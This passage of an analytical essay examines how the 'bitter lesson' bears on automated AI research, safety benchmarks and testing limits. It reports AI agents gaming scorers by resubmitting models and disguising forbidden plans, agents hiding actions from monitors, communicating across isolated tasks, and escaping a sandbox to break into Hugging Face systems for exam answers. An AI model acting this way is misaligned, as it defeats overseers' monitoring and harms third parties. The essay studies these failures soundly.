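A method that raises a model from 0.4 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect, scores 0.5. The program combines the scores on the benchmarks by taking their geometric mean, which is zero if any one of them is zero. A method that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0 gets 0 overall, although its ordinary average is 0.6. The agents therefore can't succeed by improving on the easy benchmarks and ignoring a hard one.

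People supplied the objective and the scorer. They chose the ten behaviours, validated the benchmarks, decided how to combine them and what would count as damage to the model, and kept one benchmark for each behaviour hidden from the agents. They also banned training on answers from stronger models, so that any improvement had to come from the method. All this required them to anticipate how a score could go up without the model getting better. Their choices mattered, because when agents worked against only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalize.

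### What the loop achieved

The top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten behaviours. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. These methods reduced the bad behaviour in nearly every test with Petri, an auditing tool designed to provoke it in open-ended conversations.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing an idea. They produced 30 ideas for seven of the ten behaviours. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, in an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while each researcher received $150 an hour.

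Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people never saw a result and so could not revise their ideas. The agents' winning score was also the highest of roughly 150. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by random error, the highest score would still be about 2.6 standard deviations too high on average.

Some agents tried to exploit that randomness. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of them the agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping for a higher score. Others imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky re-run of a method that already worked well. The count includes only cheating that the monitor recognized, and Chen and colleagues note that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

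They also let a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 5, write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours. The best, with about 2,400 examples, brought the early version to 65% on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. In this experiment, Sonnet 5 was optimizing for the same audit that gave the final score, whereas in the main experiments nobody had used Petri to choose a method.

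The study also compared 30 runs that started from a human idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the two groups did about equally well. This comparison is the study's closest test of Wen's claim about taste, though Wen is one of its three authors. As Chen and colleagues point out, the comparison doesn't test whether human ideas help at all, because both groups read the same published research. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods built on an approach people had already published. In a separate sycophancy run without the literature review, the score fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, but this is only suggestive because each condition had one run.

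So there is reasonable evidence that an extra human suggestion adds little when the target is clear, the literature is good and an attempt takes half an hour. Chen and colleagues expect harder failures to appear only in work that lasts for days, where an agent can't try hundreds of ideas. For such work, they suggest training a forecaster to predict whether a method will work before anyone runs it. This forecasting would be a form of analysis, and it would be useful because experiments take so long.

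### Research questions without a score

Many research questions have no benchmark. Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended, includes many tasks whose results people cannot easily check. An automated research programme could then produce convincing work with critical errors that nobody notices, leaving people confident that an unsafe system is safe.

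In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions of this kind. They took the central questions of two papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference but not yet public, so no agent could look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other asked for a way to detect when a table of data does not fit a model's assumptions. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each, with $3,000 to spend on its own computation and separate credit for running experiments. The original authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches, then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

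The reviewers rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had done all the engineering, including repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments, and the authors thought the agents' initial hypotheses resembled their own. But the agents abandoned those hypotheses after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other considered six approaches, rejected them all within fourteen hours, then argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, who reviewed that paper, called this inference "a huge leap".

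The agents also had AI reviewers, who made many of the same criticisms as the human experts. Over fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they should have changed their approach. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent, so a shortage of compute doesn't explain the result. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it spent the full $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test the best one properly.

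These agents followed something close to the run-first rule. They ran many experiments quickly, but then misjudged what the results showed and chose the wrong next steps. Research taste and analysis are supposed to help with both of those tasks.

However, two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They plan to repeat the tests with newer models. A larger study, *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), supports the same conclusion. It tested eight agents on 100 tasks taken from published science, 70 of which had no computable score. Fei and colleagues sorted the failures into 45 patterns and traced them to one weakness: the agents didn't reliably check their conclusions against their evidence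 and revise them. An AI judge did most of the sorting. On the 50 of 800 runs that human experts also labeled, its labels agreed fairly well with theirs, but Fei and colleagues have less confidence in the patterns that concern how an agent thinks.

### How much structure a research agent needs

If a person's taste in experiments is a kind of built-in knowledge, so is a hand-written procedure for doing research. Developers often run a language model within such a procedure, called a harness, which might determine when the model refines its best attempt, when it starts again and how several agents share the work.

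Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, tested whether these procedures help. They used MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions that people had already entered, and gave each method the same model, hardware and time. Letting the model run code and inspect files directly helped a lot, but elaborate search rules did not. They compared four rules over 24 hours, including always continuing from the latest attempt, always continuing from the best one, and starting afresh each time. The largest difference between any two rules in percentile rank among human competitors was 2.71 points, with a confidence interval from −1.44 to 6.60. One long session in which the model managed its own search won medals significantly more often than any of the four.

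That simple arrangement also matched or beat four published harnesses with every leading model Brilliantov and colleagues tried. With a smaller model, Gemma 4 31B, one of the harnesses had a higher average, although the confidence intervals overlapped. They rightly connect their results to the bitter lesson. Hand-written guidance may help a weak model, as Sutton's second observation would suggest, but it stops helping as models improve. However, this is evidence for the claim about AI design rather than the rule for researchers. The successful agent decided for itself when to run something and when to think, and it had no built-in preference for experiments.

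*The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) seems to disagree about what matters most, arguing that the main bottleneck in automated research is how agents use feedback, not how many ideas they generate. It compares the research loop to fuzz testing, which looks for bugs in software by running it on huge numbers of altered inputs. Most runs find no bug, so modern fuzz-testing programs also record which parts of the software each input reached, and concentrate on inputs that reached somewhere new. A separate check decides whether a run has exposed a bug.

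Most experiments don't produce a discovery. He and colleagues therefore want each one to give an easily obtained measure of progress, such as whether it ruled out an explanation or found where a pattern breaks down. The agent should use that measure to choose its next experiment. Evidence that the agent could not optimize against, such as a hidden test or a replication, should determine whether a result counts as a discovery.

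Without such guidance, extra compute brings diminishing returns. He and colleagues cite evidence that when a model makes repeated attempts without feedback, the share of problems it solves grows with the logarithm of the number of attempts. Going from 100 attempts to 1,000 adds about as much as going from 10 to 100. Feedback can do much better. A fuzzer called Angora, which calculates how to change an input, satisfied 97.0% of the conditions it encountered in one program, compared with 77.4% for random changes. In a simulated physics world, a research agent that kept track of what it had not yet explored discovered a hidden law, while agents that only tried to fit their existing data did not. That is only one example, and the paper proposes broader tests without reporting their results.

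The two papers may be compatible. Brilliantov and colleagues found that a strong model already uses feedback to direct its search, so an outside rule for doing so is redundant. They also found that the agents didn't always recognize their best submission, which limits the benefit of producing better ones. A separate final test is meant to catch this problem. Running three agents in parallel raised the best submission from the 69th percentile to the 72nd, but the submission the agents chose rose only from 66.5 to 67.8. The confidence intervals overlap, so the exact figures are uncertain.

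Neither paper covers how to choose a research question. MLE-bench supplies the task and a way to score it, and He and colleagues say their analogy applies only once someone has defined the problem and what would count as a discovery.

### Proofs produced by machines

The premise that analysis cannot grow with compute was nearly true when people did most of the analysis. Mathematics now provides strong evidence against that premise, because an agent can search for proofs in the same four steps it uses for experiments. It proposes an argument, tries to complete it, checks it and keeps what passes. The check can also be better than most experimental scores. Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify, gives the same result every time, so an agent gains nothing by resubmitting a failed proof.

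*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes two large examples from the summer of 2026. One concerns the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that certain points of a mathematical function all lie on one line. People had proved this for about 42% of the points, and an unreleased version of Claude raised the figure to more than 66%. Claude generated over 600 initial ideas, used about sixty subordinate agents and wrote about 31 million tokens of mathematics. People then condensed the argument and looked for gaps before it was formalized in Lean.

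In September OpenAI announced that about ten thousand agents had spent 88 hours on a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The claimed result is that a smooth outside force can make a solution break down in finite time. The agents produced around 130 billion tokens, and the Lean version took another 17 hours. Independent mathematicians had not finished reviewing the result when Gusev and Bernal Neira wrote. The reviewers had to check, among other things, that the statement in Lean matched the mathematical claim, since a computer can verify a proof of the wrong theorem.

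On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, and most of the results came from one fixed procedure that used an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation. There was about one family for every eleven problems attempted, though a family may not match a single problem. Because the number of attempts is known, the release is easier to judge than OpenAI's earlier hand-picked selection, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

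The release has important limits. Many of the proofs have Lean versions, but OpenAI says that some of the others may contain errors. Two of the best-known results, on the Riemann zeta function and the Hodge conjecture, did not follow the standard procedure. OpenAI released only the manuscripts it considered significant enough to publish. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the independent mathematicians who advised the company have not endorsed the findings. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that OpenAI did not disclose the prompts or computing time for each problem. It quotes the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who said that until others can use the model and replicate the results, people should "treat any claims about one-shotting problems with a single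 agent as unverified".

Even if many of the unchecked papers turn out to be wrong, the proofs that Lean has verified are analysis that someone produced using compute. But most of these proofs are about pure mathematics, and a supporter of the research norm could say that the theory of machine learning is harder to automate. *VALG* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to automate it with a system of agents. The system first writes down a precise theorem and a plan for proving it as a network of smaller results. It checks that these results would together prove the theorem, then tries to prove each one. When an attempt fails, the system works out whether the fault is in one step, in the plan or in the theorem itself. It changes the theorem only in the last case, and records how the new version relates to the original question.

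Zhang and colleagues tried the system on nine problems from five papers on open questions in learning theory, and it produced 22 candidate theorems. In two of the nine runs, a candidate matched the scope of the original problem. The other seven runs produced special cases, results about restricted methods, or theorems that needed extra assumptions. The system's own reviewing agents had accepted all 22 candidates, which is much weaker evidence than a check in Lean. VALG shows that compute can produce analysis of machine learning, but it does not yet show that the analysis is reliable. Checking that a theorem answers the original question matters as much as checking its proof, because an agent that replaced each hard problem with an easier one without saying so could report nine successes out of nine.

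People's time is still scarce, but now they need it for checking results. Gusev and Bernal Neira had groups of agents work on several areas of theory and physical science. Within weeks, the agents had produced work that would take the two researchers at least several months to review. The researchers found no major scientific error in the part they had checked. Running a hundred times as many experiments would create the same difficulty if someone had to interpret every result, and analysis would then become more valuable as experiments became easier to run.

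Once machines can search for proofs, the argument from computing power no longer favors experiment over theory. The design claim applies equally to an agent that trains models and an agent that proves theorems, so a laboratory that accepts the claim has reason to automate both kinds of research.

The argument supports preferring work that can be checked quickly and reliably, because compute can then replace much of the human judgement the work used to need. Proofs in Lean can be checked this way, and so can some experiments, such as half-hour training runs with well-chosen benchmarks. The personas experiments lacked such a check, and most causal explanation and hazard analysis still does, because nobody has a program that can test whether the reasoning is right.

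## How slogans merge the two claims

People can also merge the design claim and the research norm without any argument, by calling both "the bitter lesson". The examples below show how this can happen, not how often it does. For each example, it helps to ask whether the statement is about what to build, how to do research, or both, and what evidence supports each part.

The clearest example is *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post by Khoja, Ren and colleagues (2024). It advises safety researchers to work on problems that more capable models won't solve by themselves, and to find those problems by measurement and not by "alignment theory". The post summarizes *Safetywashing*, a longer paper from the Center for AI Safety by Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024). The title is their word for presenting an improvement in a model's general ability as progress on safety.

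The first piece of advice does come from Sutton. If compute keeps getting cheaper, models will keep getting more capable. A safety property that improves with capability will then improve whether or not safety researchers work on it, so they should work on properties that stay the same or get worse. This advice is about which problems to study, not whether to study them by experiment or analysis, but it is a natural extension of the design claim. A safety researcher who spends years correcting a fault that larger models won't have is in much the same position as the programmers who taught chess strategy to their machines.

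The advice is limited because a problem that shrinks with scale can still do harm before it disappears. Ren and colleagues also warn that more capable models are not safer overall, because they are more useful to people who want to misuse them.

### How Ren and colleagues measured capability and safety

To find out which safety properties improve with capability, Ren and colleagues compared 26 chat models, which had been through extra training to follow instructions, and did a separate analysis of 27 base models, which had not. They used three steps:

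1. They collected each model's scores on twelve tests of general ability, including mathematics, common sense and medical knowledge.
2. They combined these into one capability score. After putting the tests on a common scale, they found the weighted sum on which the models differed most, known as the first principal component. It accounted for 70.8% of the variation among the chat models.
3. They ranked the models by capability and by their score on each safety benchmark, with higher scores meaning safer, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. It is 100% if the order is the same, −100% if it is reversed, and near zero if the rankings are unrelated.

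The tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues counted anything below 40% as low.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability (chat models) |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | The model understands long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | It recognizes everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
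| MT-Bench | It gives the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats groups alike when making decisions | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | It resists prompts written to get around its safety training | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability. QuALITY is on the list because people have used it to study how to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors.

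A commenter on the post objected that these correlations describe the past. More capable models tend to be newer, and developers may also have given them more safety training. One of the researchers agreed that the correlations depend on the choice of models and tests, and said they were only a starting point for working out which problems will persist. In a footnote, Khoja and colleagues add that TruthfulQA seemed less correlated with scale among weaker models, and that sycophancy may well follow the same pattern. If so, the −66.8% figure doesn't prove that sycophancy will persist. Following the first piece of advice therefore requires forecasting how a problem's correlation with scale will change, as well as measuring it now.

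### The case against alignment theory

The second piece of advice is about how to do research. Khoja and colleagues say that intuitive arguments from alignment theory predict these correlations poorly, and that deep learning is "too often counterintuitive" for abstract reasoning to track.

The paper defines "alignment theory" narrowly, as abstract, top-down arguments about how deep learning behaves that are used to set research priorities. It exempts broader speculation about risks, and it credits early conceptual work with the useful idea of corrigibility, which is roughly an AI system's willingness to let people correct it. The conclusion is less careful. It calls alignment theory "a counterproductive paradigm for guiding ML safety research" and says that empirical measurement should replace it. Elsewhere the paper says that intuitive distinctions of this kind "should never be relied upon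 or taken seriously", which is close to the zero-weight rule.

As evidence, the paper sets out verbal arguments for and against working on most of its safety areas, then reports the correlations. The best example is adversarial robustness, a system's ability to withstand inputs that would fool it. Someone could argue that robustness is separate from intelligence, since optical illusions fool intelligent people. Someone else could answer that a truly intelligent system wouldn't fall for crude tricks. The measurements support each side in part, because the correlation depends on the kind of input. Among vision models, performance on naturally confusing photographs had a 97.9% correlation with ordinary accuracy. For photographs that an attacker had subtly altered, the correlation was −41.8%.

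None of this evidence comes from Sutton or depends on the price of computation. The correlations would be just as hard to guess if chips never improved again. The researchers use the name "bitter lesson" only for their advice on choosing problems. But the name is also the title of a post against abstract argument, so a reader who remembers the title and the argument could easily think Sutton argued against theory.

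The evidence for the second piece of advice is also weaker than the evidence for the first. Ren and colleagues did not ask any alignment theorists to predict the correlations, and they did not count how many arguments turned out to be right. Dan Hendrycks, one of the paper's authors, wrote the lists of arguments. Several of these, such as the claim that ethics varies from culture to culture, concern whether an area matters and imply nothing about a correlation.

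Some of the analysis by Ren and colleagues does predict the results. They skip the verbal arguments about weapons knowledge because a test that rewards ignorance "obviously" correlates negatively with capability. The measured correlations ranged from −81.1% to −87.5%.

Another example concerns calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Across chat models, one common measure, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while another, root-mean-square calibration error, had a correlation of only 20.1%. Ren and colleagues explain the difference with algebra. The Brier score equals the squared calibration error plus the average of *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance that an answer given with a certain confidence is correct. If one model is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, and another is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time,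 both are perfectly calibrated. But that average is 0.24 for the first model and 0.09 for the second, so the more accurate model gets a much lower, and therefore better, Brier score. Anyone who did this calculation in advance could have predicted that the Brier score would follow accuracy.

At least one alignment theorist had also made an argument that later results supported. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), Nate Soares wrote that answering moral questions convincingly mostly shows that a model can predict what people would say, and reveals little about what the model pursues. The next year, Ren and colleagues found that scores on ETHICS, a test of moral knowledge, rose with capability, while scores on their tests of how models behave did not. Soares wasn't forecasting a correlation, and one success doesn't show that such arguments predict well in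 general. Testing that would require collecting predictions before making the measurements.

Their most practical recommendation is that anyone who introduces a safety benchmark should report its correlation with capability. This applies the testing rule and doesn't depend on the dispute, so a theorist could accept it too.

### Later studies of the same correlations

Later studies support the habit of measuring, but they also show how easy a correlation is to misread. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and picks out the unsafe ones. The headline score had a 76% correlation with a test of general knowledge. For specificity, the share of safe records that a model correctly calls safe, the correlation was only 16%, though it had been 85%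 for the first nine models they tested.

They also saw an apparent trade-off among seven models: those with higher specificity on R-Judge tended to do worse on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks. The correlation was −64% for those seven models but 2% for 18 models. When Wang and colleagues repeatedly drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 50% in either direction.

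R-Judge's headline score has a further flaw. A program that calls every record unsafe scores 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results, all of which can tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. The score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, the program's score can be calculated without running a model, as (2 × 0.527) ÷ (1 + 0.527), or 0.690.

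A larger study by Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, supports part of the original finding. It tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and also found that some kinds of safety benchmark are more closely related to capability tests than to one another. The results held for models released before and after October 2024. But the benchmarks' labels were often unreliable. For example, one question in BBQ, a popular test of social bias, states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly, and accuracy on BBQ was more closely related to reasoning tests than to other bias tests.

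Desai and colleagues also found that a shared language-model judge predicted whether two benchmarks would rank models alike better than a shared concept, such as reasoning or refusal, did. A high correlation between a safety test and a capability test may therefore come partly from the scoring.

The benchmarks that don't correlate with capability often don't correlate with one another either. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reuses the data and code from the 2024 paper to compare them. Many of the correlations were very low, except among three tests of jailbreak resistance. Khoja and colleagues had themselves said that safety properties are "not a monolith".

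In the original paper, Ren and colleagues suggested that scores on tests of moral knowledge rise with capability, while scores on tests of propensity, or how a model tends to behave, may not. They told readers not to trust this distinction without measurements, but it has held up fairly well. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are to take dangerous actions, reports a correlation of only about 10% between general capability and safety. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −44% between knowledge and avoiding blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios, though with only 21 models.

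In 2024, Ren and colleagues treated LMSYS Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers, as a benchmark for alignment. They found a 62.1% correlation with capability and complained that calling such a test a safety benchmark made it look like something different. *PropensityBench* later used ratings from the same site, by then called LMArena, as its measure of capability, which supports their complaint.

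### "Bitter lesson pilled" as a test of ideas

In *Animals vs Ghosts*, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy (2025) says that Sutton's essay has become almost a biblical text among people who work on the most advanced language models. They routinely ask whether an idea is "bitter lesson pilled", meaning that it automatically benefits from added computation, and treat the answer as a sign of whether the idea will work or is even worth pursuing. This is one insider's account, and Karpathy doesn't say how often the answer decides what researchers do.

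The question is about what to build, but researchers ask it when choosing what to try, so it affects how they do research, though not in the way the research norm recommends. They are judging an idea by its structure before anyone has run it at scale, and the zero-weight rule does not allow rejecting an idea on those grounds.

The test rests on evidence that language models improve steadily with more compute. Karpathy finds it amusing that Sutton doubts whether these models pass. He thinks Sutton has a point, because people wrote the training text, curated the examples for later training, and still adjust the mix of tasks for reinforcement learning. In his view, nobody yet has an algorithm that could be left to learn from experience. If researchers had applied the test strictly, they would have ignored language models, the approach that has served them best.

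Karpathy calls language models "practically" bitter lesson pilled, at least compared with what came before. This looser standard is more useful, but it lets people apply it strictly to ideas they dislike and leniently to their own. Karpathy sees the lesson as an ideal to pursue but not necessarily reach, since even a newborn zebra, which can run within a few dozen minutes, relies on what evolution has put into its brain.

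He also thinks researchers are probably not bitter lesson pilled enough. He suspects there are more powerful ideas than "exhaustive benchbuilding and benchmaxxing", or building benchmarks and pushing up the scores. Here he uses the lesson to argue against a highly experimental way of working.

Jiaxin Wen's claim that research taste matters less as compute grows is about how people choose ideas, not how AI systems are designed. Evidence for it has to come from research, such as comparisons between human and automated choices of ideas, rather than from the history of computer chess.

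### Uses that keep the claims apart

Some writers apply the lesson to design without objecting to analysis. Lance Martin, a software engineer, describes a program he built in 2024 to research a topic on the web and write a report. Language models at the time were unreliable at calling tools such as a search function, so he fixed the procedure in advance. One call to a model divided the topic into sections, and other calls then researched and wrote them in parallel.

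Within months models had become much better at using tools, but Martin's program could not benefit because it followed a fixed procedure. He replaced the procedure with a group of agents that could plan their own research. The reports were still disjointed because he had kept the rule that each agent wrote its own section. When he moved all the writing to a single final step, the program reached the top ten on a public benchmark.

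Martin's advice follows a talk by Hyung Won Chung of OpenAI, who recommends adding the structure that today's compute and data require and removing it later. This advice closely fits Sutton's second and third observations. It also requires analysis, since Martin's first rule is to work out what an application assumes about the model. His evidence is a single project in which the models and the design changed together, so it can't show how much each change helped.

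*The Sweet Lesson*, a forum post, applies the design claim to safety by arguing that methods for making AI safe should themselves improve with more compute. The post distinguishes this point about what a solution should look like from Ren and colleagues' point about which problems to work on.

Drawing on a talk by the researcher Geoffrey Irving, the post argues that theorists should work out what a method would do with ample compute and data, and experimenters should check whether the theory's conditions hold in practice. More compute brings a method closer to this limiting behavior, so that behavior has to be safe. The proposal has no results to support it yet, but it shows that someone can accept the design claim and conclude that theory matters more.

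Soares comes to a similar conclusion from a gloomier starting point. He reads the lesson as suggesting that the fastest way to build more powerful systems will probably continue to reveal little about how they work, not that researchers have nothing to discover about their inner workings. If he is right, researchers have to pursue that understanding separately. Soares thinks people have little chance of aligning smarter-than-human AI without it.

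A commenter on Soares's post disputed the picture of AI engineers as people who no longer try to understand anything, and compared them to the Wright brothers, who began with the accepted aerodynamic data, realized that much of it was wrong, and gathered their own. This is a fair objection to Soares's description of the field, but it doesn't affect his reading of Sutton.

Nielsen doubts the design claim but accepts that researchers "need to proceed empirically". He thinks it is a mistake to expect first principles to show whether built-in knowledge or computation will work better on a given problem, and he treats the bitter lesson as one heuristic to keep in mind.

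### How the wording shifts

Slogans can merge the two claims by leaving out what Sutton compares computation with. His essay opens by saying that general methods that use computation are the most effective, and John D. Cook points out in *Rich Sutton's bitter lesson of AI* that you have to read further to find out "compared to what". Sutton is comparing them with methods that build human knowledge into a system. If a slogan omits this, readers can assume the comparison is with anything that people contribute.

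The venture capital firm a16z, for example, describes the lesson as a choice between clever algorithms, clever engineering and brute-force compute, and says compute is the best choice. Sutton has said instead that researchers need fancy algorithms that scale. The a16z version is still about building AI, but it could easily become a rule for research. A team that believes compute beats cleverness might question whether to spend a week thinking about a training run before starting it.

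The claims can also merge when "build in" becomes "think about", as in the sentence from Sutton's essay about simple ways to think about the contents of minds. Ren and colleagues make a related shift in *Safetywashing* when they summarize Sutton as saying that "AI research methodologies" designed for a constant level of compute give way to ones that use more. Sutton was writing about methods that AI systems use, such as search. A research methodology is usually a way of finding things out, so on its own the summary sounds like a claim about how to do research. This does little harm in the paper, because they use the summary only to decide which problems to study.

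A third shift is to use "scales" as if it meant "tested". A method scales if more compute would make it better, and it is tested if someone has run it and measured the result. Stockfish's hand-written evaluation was tested an enormous number of times and still lost to a method that made better use of computation. An idea can also be "bitter lesson pilled" before anyone has tried it.

Even when a method measurably improves with compute, it may be improving at the wrong thing. A commenter on *The Sweet Lesson* gives the example of training a language model against a reward model, a second network that predicts how much people will like an answer. With more training, the predicted approval keeps rising, but after a while the answers get worse by the standard the reward model was supposed to represent. A larger reward model narrows the gap between predicted approval and that standard. Researchers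 who look only at predicted approval will see a method that scales well, and will need a separate measure of quality to discover the problem.

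## When the experiment itself can cause harm

Every experiment in Sutton's essay was easy to repeat. If a chess program played badly, it lost a game, and its programmers changed something and tried again. They could find out which program played better without harming anyone. Running a system is a much worse way to find out whether it is safe to run, because if it isn't, the team learns this from the damage.

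### Conditions for safe trial and error

Trial and error works well when failures are visible, bounded, reversible and representative of later use. Computer chess meets all four conditions, but a test of an AI agent's hacking skill may meet none of them.

| Condition | Chess program on Fishtest | AI agent in a hacking test |
|---|---|---|
| Visible: people notice the failure | The program loses | The agent may act where nobody is looking |
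| Bounded: the damage stays small | One lost game | The agent may reach other people's computers |
| Reversible: someone can undo it | Developers reject the change | Nobody can take back stolen data |
| Representative: later failures will be similar | Users play much the same kind of game | The agent may behave differently when it can tell that it is in a test |

How far a test meets these conditions depends on how people set it up. The same agent can do much less damage on a computer with no network connection. But before the run, the team has to use hazard analysis to establish that the computer has no connection and that the agent has no other way to reach outside it.

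### How much a clean record proves

Suppose that each run has the same probability *p* of a harmful failure and that no run affects another. The probability that *n* runs all go well is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small *p* the bound is about 3/*n*. With 300 clean runs, the bound is about 1%. Lowering it to one in a million takes about three million clean runs. The true rate may be far below the bound, but researchers can't tell that from the test record.

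A system that fails once per million runs would fail about three times during those three million runs, and would have only a 5% chance of finishing them without a failure. To have a 95% chance of passing, it would need to be nearly sixty times safer than that. If each failure harms somebody, the team will probably cause several accidents during testing even when the system is exactly as safe as they hoped.

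Engineers met this problem long before modern AI. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers programs that control aircraft and nuclear reactors. If the probability of failure in a ten-hour mission must be one in a billion, testers running a single copy would wait over a million years, on average, to see one failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait 114 years.

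Fixing each bug as it appears doesn't solve the problem. Butler and Finelli took data from an earlier experiment in which programmers had removed six bugs from a program one at a time. The chance of failure on a given input was 98% after the first fix and less than 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability. Waiting for the last of them to cause a failure would take about 340,000 years, because the program fails less often as it improves, so the programmers learn less.

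Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made a similar argument the same year in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If testers know little about a program except that it has run for a thousand hours without failing, they should give it only about even odds of surviving the next thousand. Littlewood and Strigini also doubted that other evidence, such as a careful design process, could make up the difference at the highest levels of reliability, so the limits of testing don't make an argument on paper any more trustworthy.

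These results rule out testing only as proof of extreme reliability. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a month, and testers can check each input in a tenth of a second, testing takes 16 days instead of a million years. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that they may miss chances to reduce risk if they only follow a standard. Whether 300 runs without a failure are enough depends on how much harm a failure would cause.

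### Where the calculation fails for AI

The 3/*n* rule is optimistic for AI systems because they violate most of its assumptions. Suppose a laboratory runs an agent 30 times on each of ten tasks, and the task almost entirely determines whether the agent misbehaves. The laboratory has 300 runs but only about ten independent trials, so the upper bound on the misbehavior rate is about 26% instead of 1%. Agents can also influence one another. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) describes agents that managed to communicate across tasks meant to be isolated.

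The failure rate may also change over time. Training changes a model at every update, so a week without failures is partly evidence about earlier versions of the model. A change in the model's surroundings can matter as much. If an agent never attacked another company's computers while it had no way to reach them, that is little evidence of what it would do if it could.

A clean record also means only that nobody saw a failure, and monitors can miss some. If they catch half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. In a pilot review, the safety organizations METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected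 its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

Finally, the calculation counts failures without considering how bad they are. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) shows how much a developer still has to argue. The sketch covers systems trained through debate, in which AI systems argue about a question and earn rewards for persuading a judge. Its developer would have to defend four claims:

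1. Training has come close to a stable point of the debate game, where neither side could do much better by changing its strategy.
2. At such a point, the system makes mistakes in no more than a small share of cases.
3. That share will not rise past a set limit during use, even though training continues.
4. Mistakes at that rate cannot lead to an unacceptable outcome.

Test results can support the second claim, but the fourth depends on how much harm one mistake could do. An error rate of 1% may be fine for a system that answers questions but disastrous for one that runs a power grid.

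### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into another company's computers. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents* reports that the agents were taking a cybersecurity exam and trying to obtain the answers. They exploited a previously unknown bug to escape their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and then got into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

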